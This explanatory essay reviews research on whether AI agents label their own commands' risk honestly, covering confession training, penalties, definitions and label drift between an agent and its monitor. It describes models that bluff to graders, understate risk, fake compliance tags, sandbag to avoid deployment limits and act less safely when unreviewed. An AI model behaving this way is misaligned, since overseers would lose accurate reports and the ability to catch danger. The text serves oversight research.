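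In language models, the incentive often comes from what a grader can check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered BUGGY had to supply an input on which the function failed, and it earned a reward only if a checker confirmed the failure. CORRECT earned a fixed reward without being checked, so a model could call a buggy function CORRECT and still be rewarded. Risk labels create the same incentive if reviewers check only work labeled HIGH, so that LOW is always rewarded and HIGH is rewarded only if the reviewer agrees.

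The baseline prediction is that honesty survives if

(chance that an honest attempt succeeds × its reward) / reward for the bluff > 1

Before this training, one of the code models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so if CORRECT earned 1 point, a confirmed bug would have to earn more than about 1.36. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, which covered logic puzzles and school mathematics as well as code, and no run above the threshold ended in a collapse into bluffing. Far above it, the models made the opposite mistake. When a confirmed bug earned three times as much as CORRECT, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. A large reward for HIGH could similarly produce an agent that marks safe commands HIGH.

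Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. All four runs that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, collapsed. The real checker rewarded better evidence, so honest attempts earned more reward as training went on. After a collapse on the same kind of puzzle, a simple statistical reading of the model's internal activity could still recover the right answer, even though the model had stopped reporting it.

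Often the reward does not depend on honest reporting. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a small model that usually admitted when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it in 20 separate runs of the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the researchers continued training ten times from one saved point halfway through, the share of failures admitted ended between 11% and 88%, the widest range in eight such tests.

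Training put some pressure on the models not to admit failure. The training method compares several answers to one puzzle and makes everything in the worse ones less likely, including an honest admission of failure at the end. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 relevant groups of answers. Yet average disclosure fell only from 68% to 63%, and half the runs ended above the starting level, so the bias was small compared with the random variation. In a control experiment, the models learned to open with "Thanks for the question." Without a rule for when to use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% between runs. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, the models in 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A label that doesn't affect the reward may therefore need an explicitly trained rule to be used consistently across training runs.

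### Penalties and partly honest labels

A developer can audit a sample of labels and subtract reward for false ones. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a penalty like this to Crawford and Sobel's model and made it grow with the size of the lie. Kartik's sender wants to seem higher than it is, whereas an agent labeling its own work wants the risk to seem lower. The agent therefore understates nearly every risk, even though it loses reward for doing so and the overseer corrects for it. It can't just start reporting honestly, because an overseer who expects understatement would take a true report of 0.6 to mean a higher risk.

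The penalty for misreporting restores information. The agent sends a different message for each higher level of risk, but it still sends the same message for the lowest levels, because an agent that already reports zero cannot understate the risk any further. As the penalty grows, the reports approach the truth, but some of the lowest levels still share a message at any finite penalty.

With only two labels, a penalty that is too small for full honesty can still produce partial honesty. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) described such equilibria in animal signaling. In the standard example, a chick that may or may not be hungry begs from its parent, and begging uses energy. Kane and Zollman's *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015) explains that when begging uses too little energy to deter chicks that aren't hungry, those chicks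 beg some of the time, and parents feed only some of the chicks that beg.

The same reasoning applies to risk labels. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and the overseer regards a missed danger as 98 times as bad as a needless stop. Without labels, the overseer would stop every command. The agent gains 1 point whenever a command runs. It loses an average of 0.8 points through audits for each command it falsely labels LOW, whether or not the command runs.

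If the agent were always honest, the overseer would run everything marked LOW, and the agent would then gain 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points from a false LOW. If the agent marked everything LOW, the overseer would stop everything, and the agent would only lose 0.8 points from a false LOW. In the equilibrium between these two cases, the agent marks all 980 safe commands and 10 of the 20 dangerous ones LOW. The overseer would lose 10 × 98 = 980 points by running those 990 commands and the same amount by stopping them, because 980 of the stops would be needless. The overseer is therefore indifferent and can run 80% of them at random. At that rate, the agent is indifferent about lying, because it gains an average of 0.8 points from a false LOW and loses 0.8.

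In this equilibrium, HIGH always means danger, and a LOW label halves the probability of danger from 2% to about 1%. But the overseer does no better than if it stopped every command. The agent gets all the benefit, because most of its safe commands run. A smaller penalty would not make the agent lie more in equilibrium. At 0.4 points, it would still mark half the dangerous commands LOW, but the overseer would trust only 40% of LOW labels. Once the penalty exceeds 1 point, the agent no longer gains by lying.

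Partial honesty may also be easier to reach than full honesty. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the begging game for each type of equilibrium, with 1,000 starting populations per version. Partly honest signalling evolved considerably more often than the fully honest, costly kind. It was still the more likely result when the same game offered both a low-cost and a high-cost signal. According to Scientific American, Bergstrom and colleagues showed in 1997 that full honesty can require such a high cost that both sides would be better off without the signal.

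That problem arises when honest senders also have to waste resources. *Handicap* theories in biology treat this waste as the guarantee of honesty, but *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* shows that, at equilibrium, honest signalling can involve no waste and can even benefit the sender. Honesty depends on the trade-off a would-be deceiver faces. A developer can therefore penalise a false LOW heavily without disadvantaging a sender whose LOW is true, if the audit can tell them apart.

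### Rewarding a confession for honesty alone

Penalties are meant to outweigh an agent's reason to mislabel its work, but they leave that reason in place. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove it. OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a *confession*, in response to a system message sent after the answer. In the confession, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.

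During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps the reward from cheating and earns another for the admission. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the training aims to make the sender's bias zero in the confession, whatever its bias in the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put the label "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the lengths right. The grader, which was bad at counting, accepted the labels. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as not met.

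OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training, designed to provoke it into cheating, inventing facts, breaking instructions and *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be a tenth if it misbehaved in 44% of cases and half if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

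The average also hides a wide spread. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 evaluations, which leaves one where it usually did not. Across five tests for invented facts, known as hallucinations, the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%. It therefore missed about 7% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to hallucinations that had not occurred in 11% of cases, so more than a fifth of its confessions were false alarms. (The published categories add up to only 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.)

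OpenAI reports that almost all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. These are failures of accuracy, and a reward for honesty cannot remove them directly. For example, an agent that deletes `old_exports` without realising that no backup exists would not know it had anything to confess.

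### Why admitting a fault might be the easiest answer

The reward model that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model could in principle learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward on the task. In the confession, denying the cheating might also work half the time, but the model can easily point to the line where it cheated, and the reward model can easily check that line. If the reward model accepts an honest account more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

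OpenAI tested this argument by using the same weak judge for both outputs in the word-count task. As the model learned tricks such as the false tags, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers. Over the same period, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly every failure.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the behaviour as a failure instead of expressing uncertainty about whether it had happened. Results got worse after training on a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. The prompt in that test included a warning that OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done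 so to stay below the limit. An overseer reading such a confession would know about the errors but might think they were honest mistakes.

Confessions are not always the best source of information about a model's behaviour. On several tests of whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may answer honestly about the instructions it lists and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes another approach, in which developers train agents to raise a flag while they act.

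### What the training actually improves

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has questioned whether confession training makes models more honest. Marks distinguishes two ways self-report training might work. It could correct a model that would otherwise lie, or it could create a channel in which the model is honest even when it lies elsewhere.

Marks thinks the evidence for correction is good, but only when the training includes situations where the model would have lied. In his group's work, training on self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models that the researchers had trained to lie. Another team trained a model to give false answers half the time and then admit them. When they left out the false answers, so that the model practised only admissions it would have made anyway, the training had almost no effect on later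 tests.

The evidence for a special channel for honest answers is weaker. Marks's group trained models to answer honestly inside a marked block and tried several ways to set the block apart from an ordinary answer. None worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then adding the block when asking the question, and the models told the same lies inside the block as outside it.

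Marks argued that OpenAI's experiment may not have contained any dishonest confessions to correct. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training, and the tests encouraged misbehaviour without giving the model an obvious reason to hide it afterwards. Barak and Wu agreed with much of this. When they examined the untrained model's errors, they found no intentional omissions there either. But they disputed that the model had merely learned what its grader rewarded, because the tests used a different judge, which checked for one specific misbehaviour at a time. Marks accepted that point and concluded that the trained model was probably more thorough.

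The remaining disagreement concerns the weak-judge experiment. Barak and Wu see it as a natural case of dishonesty, because the model learned to trick the grader without anyone training it to lie, and still learned to confess. Marks wanted to see the same run without the confession reward, since a model that learns a trick might also become better at describing it. The OpenAI researchers expected that confessions would not have improved without the reward, but they had not made the comparison. The answer matters to an overseer because greater thoroughness helps with faults the model overlooked but gives little protection if later training gives the model a reason to hide them.

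Separating the parameters is one way to keep such a reason out of the reports. *Split Personality Training* (2026) places the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is inactive while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the main model behaves, whereas OpenAI's method adjusts the same parameters for both outputs.

Even with separate parameters, training still requires an accurate reward. An admission of cheating is easy to check because it directs the judge to the evidence, but a claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the original work. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement in a way the judge would notice only one time in 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that the judge would misunderstand an honest explanation and mark it as inaccurate, the model can expect a higher reward for confessing to a few trivial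 faults and omitting the tampering. Researchers at OpenAI have considered giving the judge more computing time than the model and penalising omissions much more heavily. If a misunderstood explanation loses the model 1 point, the penalty for a detected omission would have to exceed 50 points for the honest report to have the higher expected reward.

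## Where a language model's labels get their first meaning

In Lewis's game the signals mean nothing at the start, and the players can settle on either code. A language model, by contrast, has already learned how people use the word "risky" before anyone asks it to label a command. It learned this mostly from documents in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training. Developers can later change the model by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or they can leave its parameters alone and put a definition in the prompt. In both cases, the way the model already uses the word can help or hinder them.

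### A word that came with the training text

Reasoning models often write "Wait" in their chain of thought before they recheck a step. The word became more common during reinforcement learning in some well-known training runs, so many people concluded that this training had taught models to use it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) checked this by counting "wait" in the output of 120 versions of openly released models.

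Eighteen of the training runs applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the word still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on worked-out reasoning, 13 came to use the word. In OLMo-3, whose developers published its intermediate versions, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens in the stage after pretraining, when the training data included reasoning transcripts. These rates show the stage at which the model began using the word often, but not which documents it learned this from.

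Reinforcement learning can still change how often a model uses a word it learned earlier in training. One recipe more than doubled the rate of "wait" in OLMo-3, and another made a small model stop using the word, which it had learned in fine-tuning.

Nobody defined "wait" for these models, so its meaning has to come from its use. Kou and colleagues took partial solutions, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and let the model continue from both. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences of 47.1% of the errors and after 19.9% of the correct versions. After reinforcement learning, those figures rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. If one step in twenty contained an error, the chance that a "wait" followed an error would be 11% before reinforcement learning and 13% after it. The word carries some information about errors, but a monitor that treated every "wait" as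 a discovered mistake would usually be wrong.

### When the definition and the habit disagree

A developer who writes a definition for HIGH wants the model to apply that definition. If the definition matches ordinary English, a correct label doesn't show whether the model applied it or just used the word in its usual sense. To tell these apart, researchers give the model a definition that conflicts with the usual sense.

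Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, did this with four models and four sets of labelled texts. In e-SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In WellXplain, it sorts posts about mental health into four aspects of well-being. In HateXplain, it sorts posts into hate speech, offensive and normal, and in WiCE, it checks claims against evidence. The researchers tried every way of swapping the definitions among the labels, so that, for example, "neutral" could be given the definition of contradiction. The table gives the score with the correct definitions, then the average with swapped ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gets 0.

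| Model | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Llama-3 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

Mohammadi and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models generally follow the definition in the prompt over what they learned in training. For e-SNLI, the numbers seem to support the opposite conclusion. The scores appear to measure agreement with the original labels, because the paper counts Llama-3 as mistaken when it gives the label that now carries the definition of "neutral". A model that obeyed the swapped definitions would therefore score very badly. If GPT-4 had applied them as accurately as it applied the correct ones, it would have averaged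 about −0.17. It averaged 0.74, so it mostly kept using the three words in the usual way. The definitions influenced GPT-4 more in the other three tasks. The smaller models' scores are harder to interpret, since some of these models could barely do the tasks even with correct definitions.

In another experiment the researchers altered the definitions. One wrong version defined a contradiction as a case in which the second sentence must be true. Llama-3's score on e-SNLI fell from 0.36 to 0.08 with definitions like this, and GPT-4 declined to answer. A subtler version defined an entailment as a case in which the second sentence is *possibly* true, instead of *necessarily* true. Many neutral pairs fit that wording, so a model that followed it should have mislabelled them, but GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the correct and the altered definition. The subtle case is more worrying for a risk scale,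 because developers make small changes to what a level includes but would not reverse its meaning. A model could ignore a small change without any sign that it had done so.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, classified each answer by whether it matched the newly assigned definition, the label's original use, or neither. This shows what a model did when it departed from the definition, which an average score doesn't. They adapted the swap test from work such as *Codebook LLMs* (2024), which examined whether models can apply political scientists' written coding rules. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested, on 200 texts of each kind.

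| Texts | New definition | Original use | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of protests | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

Fine-tuning two smaller models on examples labelled by people made them more accurate under the original definitions. It also made them more likely to keep using those definitions after the researchers swapped them. The share of answers that did so rose by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset, while the share that followed the new definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points. A company that fine-tuned an agent on last year's risk labels might therefore find that the agent applied last year's policy very well but changed little when given a new definition in the prompt.

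Examples that match the new definitions help much more. When Mishra and colleagues gave every label a different label's definition but left the prompt's examples labelled the old way, the smaller Mistral model scored about 0.02 out of 1 by the new definitions. Relabelling the same examples to match raised its score to between 0.49 and 0.70. Examples alone may not be enough, at least for small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" reversed. On new reviews, 52.6% of its answers followed the reversed code and 47.4% followed the usual one. Either code would work equally well in Lewis's game, but this model mixed the two, so a reader using either one would have been wrong about half the time. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which much larger models learned the reversal.

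Swapping definitions is an extreme test, because developers usually want to move a boundary, not swap the labels on either side of it. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested something closer to the ordinary case by asking nine models to find toxic posts, sometimes with a definition borrowed from a different dataset. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's identity, lowered the share of posts that the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points. A broad definition, which covered any disruptive behaviour in a game, raised it by 13 points. The models did move the boundary, and their stated confidence was no lower when the definition was wrong for the task, averaging between 85% and 91% throughout.

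Changing where a model draws a category's boundary is different from correcting its individual judgements. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the category's name, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Some of these errors may have come from the instructions or the reference labels rather than the models. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model can disagree with a reference label because it failed to apply a clear rule, because nobody wrote the rule down, or because the label is doubtful.

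Risk scales in prompts tend to leave a lot undefined. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) contains a typical one, with a single line for each level. Its "high" covers "Risky operations with significant potential consequences", and its "medium" covers "Moderate risk operations". A model can't learn what counts as risky from these definitions, because they use the word themselves. It has to rely on the meanings of "risky", "moderate" and "significant" that it learned in pretraining. This will often work, since wiping a disk is riskier than listing a folder in the ordinary sense of the word. It's more likely to fail where a team's policy departs from ordinary usage, as OpenHands' sample alternative does in its treatment of file changes.

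Longer instructions improve accuracy. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to classify political events. The models' average score rose from 0.46 with only category names to 0.57 with short definitions, and to 0.63 with worked examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing only the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the labels. Test results for a risk scale that starts with LOW may therefore not fully apply to the same scale starting with HIGH.

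None of these experiments involved an agent labeling its own commands, and most used models that were small or old by late 2026. The percentages may well differ for the strongest current models.

### Risky in the abstract, in a record and in action

A model may also apply the same word differently depending on how it encounters a case. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* compared three tests built from the same 328 records of an agent doing something risky with simulated tools. In the knowledge test, the model read a general description, such as a user with a nearly full disk and an agent that deleted files without checking whether they were important, and said whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it read the actual record, including the user's request, the agent's actions and the results. In the execution test, it took over the task just before the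 risky step and decided what to do next. Another model scored the proposed actions, and only the top safety score counted as a pass.

All the models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. They passed the identification test between 60.3% and 88.4% of the time, and the execution test between 4.8% and 25.6% of the time. The gap between spotting a risk in a record and avoiding it in action was no smaller for models with higher general ability, or for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning.

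The near-perfect knowledge scores are less impressive than they look, because every case was risky and a model that answered "yes" to everything would have passed the knowledge and identification tests perfectly. The general descriptions also stated the fault outright, as in "without verifying their importance", whereas a reader of the record has to notice that a check never happened. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the model missed a fact, even though it used "risky" in the normal sense. Still, the lower scores are more useful to an overseer, because an agent labels its commands in the middle of a long record, with nobody there to summarise the situation.

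The failures in action look more like a problem of behaviour than of meaning. Nobody asked the model for a label in the execution test, so it could delete the files without using the word "risky". Adding safety guidelines to the prompt as a reminder raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 9.1% to 53.6%. When the same model restated the situation in general terms and then reviewed each proposed action, the rate reached 72.3%. If GPT-4o had meant something else by "risky", a GPT-4o reviewer would have misunderstood it too.

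In OpenHands, the model outputs the risk level together with the command, and none of the three tests reproduces this. The label could resemble an answer in the identification test, or the lapse that produced the command could also produce a LOW label. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation. It had 20 models write a thought and an action at the same point in a task, then graded whether the thought recognised the risk and whether the action was safe. Models that recognised a risk generally acted more safely, but recognition didn't guarantee a safe action.

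The models in that comparison were more recent, and the strongest took unsafe actions in only 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked. When there was none, the rate rose to between 27% and 40%, and for general open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to between 58% and 83%. When the researchers rewrote scenarios so that nobody would review the action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases a model had originally handled safely became unsafe. An action can be safe only because someone will check it first, so many of these models may have simply acted as they did before the rewrite. A risk label can also depend on someone checking. If a model learned to use LOW where a person always looked over the commands, its LOW may understate the danger of commands that nobody reviews.

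### Asking a model what a word means to it

One could ask the model what it means by HIGH, but it is hard to know whether the answer describes how the model uses the word or is only a plausible dictionary definition. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found a way to check, using words whose origin they knew because they had invented them.

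A language model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and gave it the same starting embedding as an unrelated word such as "accurate". They froze all the model's other parameters, so whatever the new word came to mean to the model had to come from its embedding. Then they took 700 questions, added "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with answers of one particular kind, such as one-sentence answers. They trained the embedding on these pairs until the word reliably produced such answers.

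They did this for seven kinds of answer, including long, flattering and wrong ones. On average, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

The researchers then asked the model to describe the new words, a method they call *self-verbalization*. The model's training had contained no descriptions of them. For the word that produced wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Because a plausible description could be a lucky invention, the researchers tested the descriptions with *plug-in evaluation*. They put the description in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Long descriptions, which a Gemini model had condensed from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, produced 83% of the full change on average. The first one-word synonym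 that Gemma offered produced 25%.

When Hewitt's team asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team at first took this for a failure, since they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise". But adding "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word "lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger model that had never seen the invented word, and cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

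Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that steers models consistently but that people would not connect with the meaning. The odd phrasing of the request doesn't seem to explain the effect, because with the same phrasing "statement" achieved 86% of the change to one-sentence answers and "record" achieved none. Some natural synonyms also failed. Gemma listed "detailed" and "lengthy" as synonyms for the word that produced long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made the answers slightly shorter, and "lengthy" achieved only 13% of the change. A person checking the two lists by eye would have wrongly crossed out "lack" and wrongly kept "detailed".

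The same could happen with a risk label. A model might explain HIGH in a way that satisfies every engineer while its labels follow some other rule, or it might give an odd explanation that is accurate. Replacing the word in the prompt with the explanation and comparing the resulting labels would help distinguish these cases. The experiments don't quite cover risk labels, which a model writes, because the model in them could only read the invented words. They also mostly used one small model. Hewitt notes that researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

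### Associations that people do not share

"Risk" is an abstract word, and people seem to understand such words partly through feelings and experiences. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychological experiments on 21 models to see whether models connect abstract words to the same kinds of things that people do. In one, the model listed four properties or situations it associated with each of 293 nouns. The researchers sorted these into sensory and bodily experience, inner states and emotions, social life, and plain word associations, then compared the mix for each noun with the mix in people's answers.

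The match was measured by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Two groups of people would have matched each other at about 0.97. The best model reached 0.38, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both among the strongest models of early 2026, reached 0.30 and 0.26. In the other experiment, which used different words and categories, the best models reached 0.37 and people reached 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states.

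The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly. They rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion or morality. The best model's ratings reached a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and here larger models did perform better. As with the knowledge test for risk, an explicit question brought out something the models didn't use otherwise.

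The experiments measured what people and models associate with abstract words, not how they apply those words to cases, so they don't show that models misapply them. A model could associate "risk" with quite different things than a person does and still call the same commands risky. But the difference in associations could matter for an unfamiliar command, where neither a definition nor a close precedent settles the label.

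Chlapanis and colleagues also found that models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, perhaps because their training data and methods overlap. This complicates using a second model to check an agent's labels. If the second model also labels a command LOW, that may be partly because the two models share associations that the engineer doesn't have.

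## How labels drift when two systems are trained together

A model that has learned the ordinary meaning of a word can lose it in later training. *Semantic drift* is a change over time in how a label is used while its form stays the same. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives an example from pairs of small translation programs. In each pair, one program turned French captions into English and the other turned that English into German. Both first learned from human translations, so the language between them started out as English. Further training then rewarded the first program for messages that helped the second produce the right German, while the second adapted to whatever the first wrote. By the end, one pair was using "punk" for "child". "Punk" appeared 15 times in the English versions of 35 captions whose human translation contained "child",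 although nothing in the training data connected the two words. The second program often translated "punk" as *Kind*, the correct German word for "child".

The same thing could happen to risk labels if a developer trained an agent and its monitor together. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) gives the clearest formal account of how two systems trained together stop using words with their ordinary meanings. Its networks had fewer than three million parameters each, while current language models have billions, but the core of the account is a calculation with two probabilities that requires no assumption about size.

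### Two probabilities

The calculation uses Lewis's game with two equally likely states and describes each player by one probability. The sender has probability s of using the ordinary word for the state it sees, and the receiver has probability r of taking the usual action for the word it receives. If the sender is a coding agent and the receiver is its monitor, s is the probability that the agent marks a dangerous command HIGH, and also the probability that it marks a safe one LOW. The probability that the monitor stops a command marked HIGH is r, which is also the probability that it runs one marked LOW.

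The monitor does the right thing if both players follow the ordinary meaning or if neither does. The expected reward is therefore

J = s·r + (1 − s)(1 − r)

Training moves each number in whichever direction raises J, at a speed proportional to the slope. The slope for s is 2r − 1 and the slope for r is 2s − 1. If we choose the unit of time to remove the factor of 2, this gives

ds/dt = r − ½  and  dr/dt = s − ½

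The sender moves towards the ordinary meaning when the receiver's probability of using that meaning is above one half, and away from it when the probability is below one half. The receiver responds to the sender in the same way, so each player learns only to adapt to the other.

Adding the two equations shows where they end up:

d(s + r)/dt = (s + r) − 1

If s + r starts above 1, it grows until both numbers reach 1. If it starts below 1, it shrinks until both reach 0 and the meanings are reversed, so that HIGH means safe and LOW means dangerous. Jacob and colleagues proved this second result. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between s and r closes over time, so the players don't settle on different codes.

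The receiver can start out mostly right and still end up reversed. Suppose r is 0.6 and s is 0.3, which sum to 0.9.

| Time | Sender follows ordinary meaning (s) | Receiver follows ordinary meaning (r) | Right acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At the start, the receiver pulls the sender towards the ordinary meaning with a strength of 0.1, and the sender pulls the receiver away from it with a strength of 0.2. The sender moves towards the ordinary meaning for a while, but the receiver moves away from it faster. The receiver crosses one half at about t = 0.55, and from then on each player pushes the other further towards the reversed code. The share of right acts rises the whole time, because the reward depends on the act and not the word. A developer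 who tracked only that share would therefore see training go well.

The model describes each player with a single number, so it cannot represent, for example, an agent that marks everything LOW. A language model has already learned English, so a starting value of 0.3 is implausible when it labels an obviously dangerous command. An agent starting at 0.9 and a monitor starting at 0.8 would strengthen the ordinary meaning of the labels as they trained together. The danger is greater for kinds of command where the agent's first labels are close to guesses. A pair could reverse the meanings of the labels for those commands and still label everything else normally.

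### If the receiver does not change

If we now hold the receiver fixed at 0.6, the sender's equation becomes ds/dt = 0.1, so s climbs from 0.3 and reaches 1 at t = 7. Wherever the sender starts, it moves to the ordinary meaning if the receiver is fixed above one half, and to the reversed meaning if the receiver is fixed below one half. But because the fixed receiver never gets better at following the labels, this pair ends up doing the right thing only 60% of the time, while the pair that reversed its code reached 100%.

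A receiver that merely learns slowly can be enough. If it learns k times as fast as the sender, the same kind of derivation shows that the pair keeps the ordinary meaning when

√k·(s − ½) + (r − ½) > 0

at the start. For the values in the example, k has to be below ¼.

A harness that always stops when the label is HIGH and always proceeds when it is LOW is a fixed receiver with r equal to 1. It therefore pushes the labels towards their ordinary meaning as strongly as possible, but only if the reward depends on the right act. If the agent is rewarded for finishing tasks, it learns to write LOW under the same harness.

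A human reader learned what "high risk" means long before the agent existed, and that understanding probably changes slowly compared with a model in training. People can therefore keep a label's meaning stable if their decisions feed into the reward. Someone who only reads the logs after training has no influence on what the labels come to mean. A monitor that trains alongside the agent gives the least protection, because its interpretation of the labels can change as fast as the agent's use of them. The two may agree perfectly on what the labels mean, while an engineer reading the same logs would misunderstand them.

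Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared how well a program's descriptions were understood by its training partner and by people. The speaker program had to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener program could pick it out. The researchers then gave the same descriptions to people. A speaker that had never learned English and had trained only with its listener succeeded 98% of the time with that listener and 50% of the time with people, the rate expected from guessing.

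They also trained speakers that already knew English, some with a listener that learned at the same time and others with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions.

| How the speaker combined English with the reward | Learning listener: partner / people | Frozen listener: partner / people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned captions and the game together | 94% / 71% | 80% / 68% |
| Learned captions first, then the game, with a penalty for straying from its earlier English | 79% / 69% | 81% / 75% |
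| Left its captioning program unchanged and learned to choose among its sentences | 92% / 81% | 93% / 86% |

Freezing the listener narrowed the gap between the two scores in every row, so success in training better predicted success with people. But freezing did not always make the descriptions clearer, as the first row shows. A plain captioning program that had never played the game scored 78% with people, higher than several speakers trained for it.

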